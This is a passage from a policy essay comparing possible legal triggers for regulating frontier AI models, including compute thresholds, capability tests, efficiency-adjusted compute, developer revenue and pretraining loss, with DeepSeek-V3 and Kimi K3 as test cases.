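Compute is a sensible first filter because a developer can estimate it before training, when no model exists to test. This matters most for open-weight models, since duties that begin after release come too late to prevent anything irreversible. Filtering by compute also directs attention to companies with large budgets and spares most small developers the cost of elaborate tests. Van der Geest (2025), in *Bigger Might Not Be Better*, acknowledges these advantages but opposes regulation that relies mainly on compute.

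She also calls compute externally verifiable, but outsiders can't determine whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro is above or below the EU threshold. A regulator with access to the developer's records could, and Mondaq reports that the Commission began using its powers to request information in August 2026. The small number of affected companies is a temporary advantage if the forecasts are roughly right.

Van der Geest, who works for the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19, objects that compute is a poor guide to both capability and harm. She cites R1 to show compute's weak link with capability. For harm, she describes a simple algorithm that the Dutch tax agency used to look for benefits fraud. It took little compute, but it wrongly flagged many low-income and minority families. The consequences included unjust debt collection and suicides.

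The Dutch case is a strong argument for regulating how governments use algorithms, but a weak argument against the 10^25 threshold, which concerns dangers that come from a model's own capabilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. The AI Act covers decisions about public benefits in a separate list of high-risk uses, which applies regardless of a system's training compute.

R1 is the more serious objection. Regulators could still learn of new dangers from the largest models, but they would have to act quickly, as the four months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 show.

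Van der Geest also warns that developers may design models to stay just below a threshold. V4-Pro's pretraining came within an estimated 3% of 10^25 FLOP, which is consistent with that. But nothing shows that DeepSeek was trying to stay below the threshold, and its shortage of chips would be reason enough to limit compute.

These objections count more against the state laws than against the AI Act, because no state official can designate a capable model that falls below the compute threshold.

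A law can also vary the threshold with the type of training data. President Biden's executive order set it at 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequence data, a thousandth of the general threshold. Such a rule can cover small specialised models in a dangerous field, but it would not have covered V3 or K3, because their developers trained them mainly on general data.

### Other triggers, applied to V3 and K3

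The table shows which triggers would have covered the two models at release. It uses the V3 score for the March 2025 version and K3's probable compute of 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Trigger | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | no | very probably |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | no | very probably not |
| More than a tenth of the largest known run | no | probably not |
| 10^25 FLOP, adjusted for efficiency since December 2023 | borderline | yes |
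| Within five index points of the best model | no, about six behind | borderline |
| Developer revenue above $500 million | unknown | unknown |
| Pretraining loss | no published score | no published score |

**Capability tests** most directly measure what the law is concerned with, and they would cover a capable model regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Choosing the test and the cutoff score is difficult. If the law had covered models within five points of the leader, it would have included R1 but not V3, although R1 needed only a few per cent more compute. K3 was about five points behind when Moonshot released it, so whether the law covered it would have depended on measurement error.

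An absolute score doesn't depend on a moving comparison. A threshold of 150 points, GPT-5's score, would cover K3 and exclude V3, but within a few years it would cover hundreds of ordinary models. Tests of specific dangerous skills seem better suited. DeepSeek's V3.1 did poorly in hacking tests in 2025, while K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. A threshold based on that attack would also have covered models with unremarkable general scores.

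Such tests require a finished model, and a developer can change the result afterwards with more post-training, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. A developer could also try to avoid regulation by training its model to do badly on the official test. A government would need the right to test open-weight models before release, so their developers must have some duties before anyone knows whether the models are dangerous.

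**Compute adjusted for efficiency** keeps the advantage of advance notice. If C is a model's training compute, r the yearly efficiency gain and t the number of years since a reference date, then

adjusted compute = C × r^t

If the gain since December 2023 is threefold, V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP becomes 9.9 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold. If the gain is sixfold, it becomes 2.0 × 10^25, twice the threshold. Even at the lower rate, K3 comes to about 3.5 × 10^26, which would put it above both the EU and US state thresholds.

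The sensitivity to r is a serious flaw in a legal rule, because estimates of the rate differ widely. An average rate also treats all developers as equally efficient, so Grok 3 would appear far more capable than R1, although they score about the same. To correct for this, a regulator would have to measure each developer's efficiency from its models' test results, and might as well use those results directly.

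The adjusted rule would also soon cover a great many models. With a threefold yearly gain, 10^25 adjusted FLOP would equal 3.7 × 10^23 actual FLOP by December 2026. With a sixfold gain, it would equal 4.6 × 10^22, which is below the level at which the Commission regards a model as general-purpose. Such broad coverage makes sense if a given capability always remains equally dangerous, but it makes less sense under the AI Act's definition, which compares a model with the most advanced ones of its time.

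**Developer-level triggers** apply to a company instead of a model. SB 53 uses revenue only to decide which frontier developers have heavier duties, but a law could drop the compute condition and cover every AI developer above a certain revenue or research budget. It would then cover OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as well as the company's larger models, and a developer couldn't avoid the law by training more efficiently.

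Revenue, however, is a poor measure of what a company can build, because a company can give a strong model away. Research spending is a better measure. Judging by Epoch AI's figures for 2024 and 2025, a threshold of $100 million a year in spending on research compute would cover OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, while a $500 million threshold would cover only OpenAI.

Without reliable figures for DeepSeek and Moonshot, one can't say how either limit would apply to V3 or K3. American and European regulators would also have trouble checking a Chinese company's accounts, particularly if it shares chips or staff with a parent company. SB 53 does count affiliates' revenue, which would matter for a company like DeepSeek that grew out of a hedge fund.

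The number of users would be easier to measure for a service such as ChatGPT. It works badly as a criterion for open-weight models, because people can run their own copies without registering. A model with few users can also be dangerous if those users are skilled hackers.

### Pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure on 22 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that developers should compare models by how well they predict text they haven't seen during training. The measure is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity:

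L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A lower loss means better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the actual next token a probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

OpenAI measured these values on its internal code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki reports that major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and he expects more new capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor their models better. He has not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

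Loss would have a clear advantage over compute as a legal trigger, because better data, architectures and optimisers all reduce the loss. A model that needed fewer FLOP to reach the same quality of prediction would therefore still be covered. Developers can also track loss during pretraining, long before they can test a finished model. Because DeepSeek released V3's base model, anyone with a suitable test text could measure its loss without relying on DeepSeek's records.

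But loss reflects almost nothing that happens after pretraining. The blog thezvi observes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, even though reasoning had made the newer model far more capable. V3 and R1 share a base model, so they would get the same score. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 would also get the same score, so a regulator using this measure would have had no warning of the jump in hacking skill between them. OpenAI acknowledges that reasoning greatly improves capabilities without reducing the loss.

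Comparing companies is also difficult. Developers divide text into tokens in different ways, and a loss per token depends on how long the tokens are. Microsoft could report a comparable 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model only because it had access to OpenAI's test text and uses the same tokens, as its AI chief Mustafa Suleyman explained in a statement quoted by thezvi. He suggested measuring loss per byte of text instead:

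bits per byte = L × tokens / (bytes × ln 2)

This corrects for token length but not for the choice of text. A model trained on a lot of code will do well on a test made of code, and one trained on the test text itself will do better still. A regulator would therefore need to use varied test text and keep it secret.

OpenAI has not published scores for V3 or K3. To test K3, a regulator would need its base model, because post-training changes how a model predicts ordinary text. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether rival companies and open-weight developers would accept a common limit. A legal duty to report the loss would be easier to adopt than a limit and would show regulators when a company's pretraining had become much more efficient.
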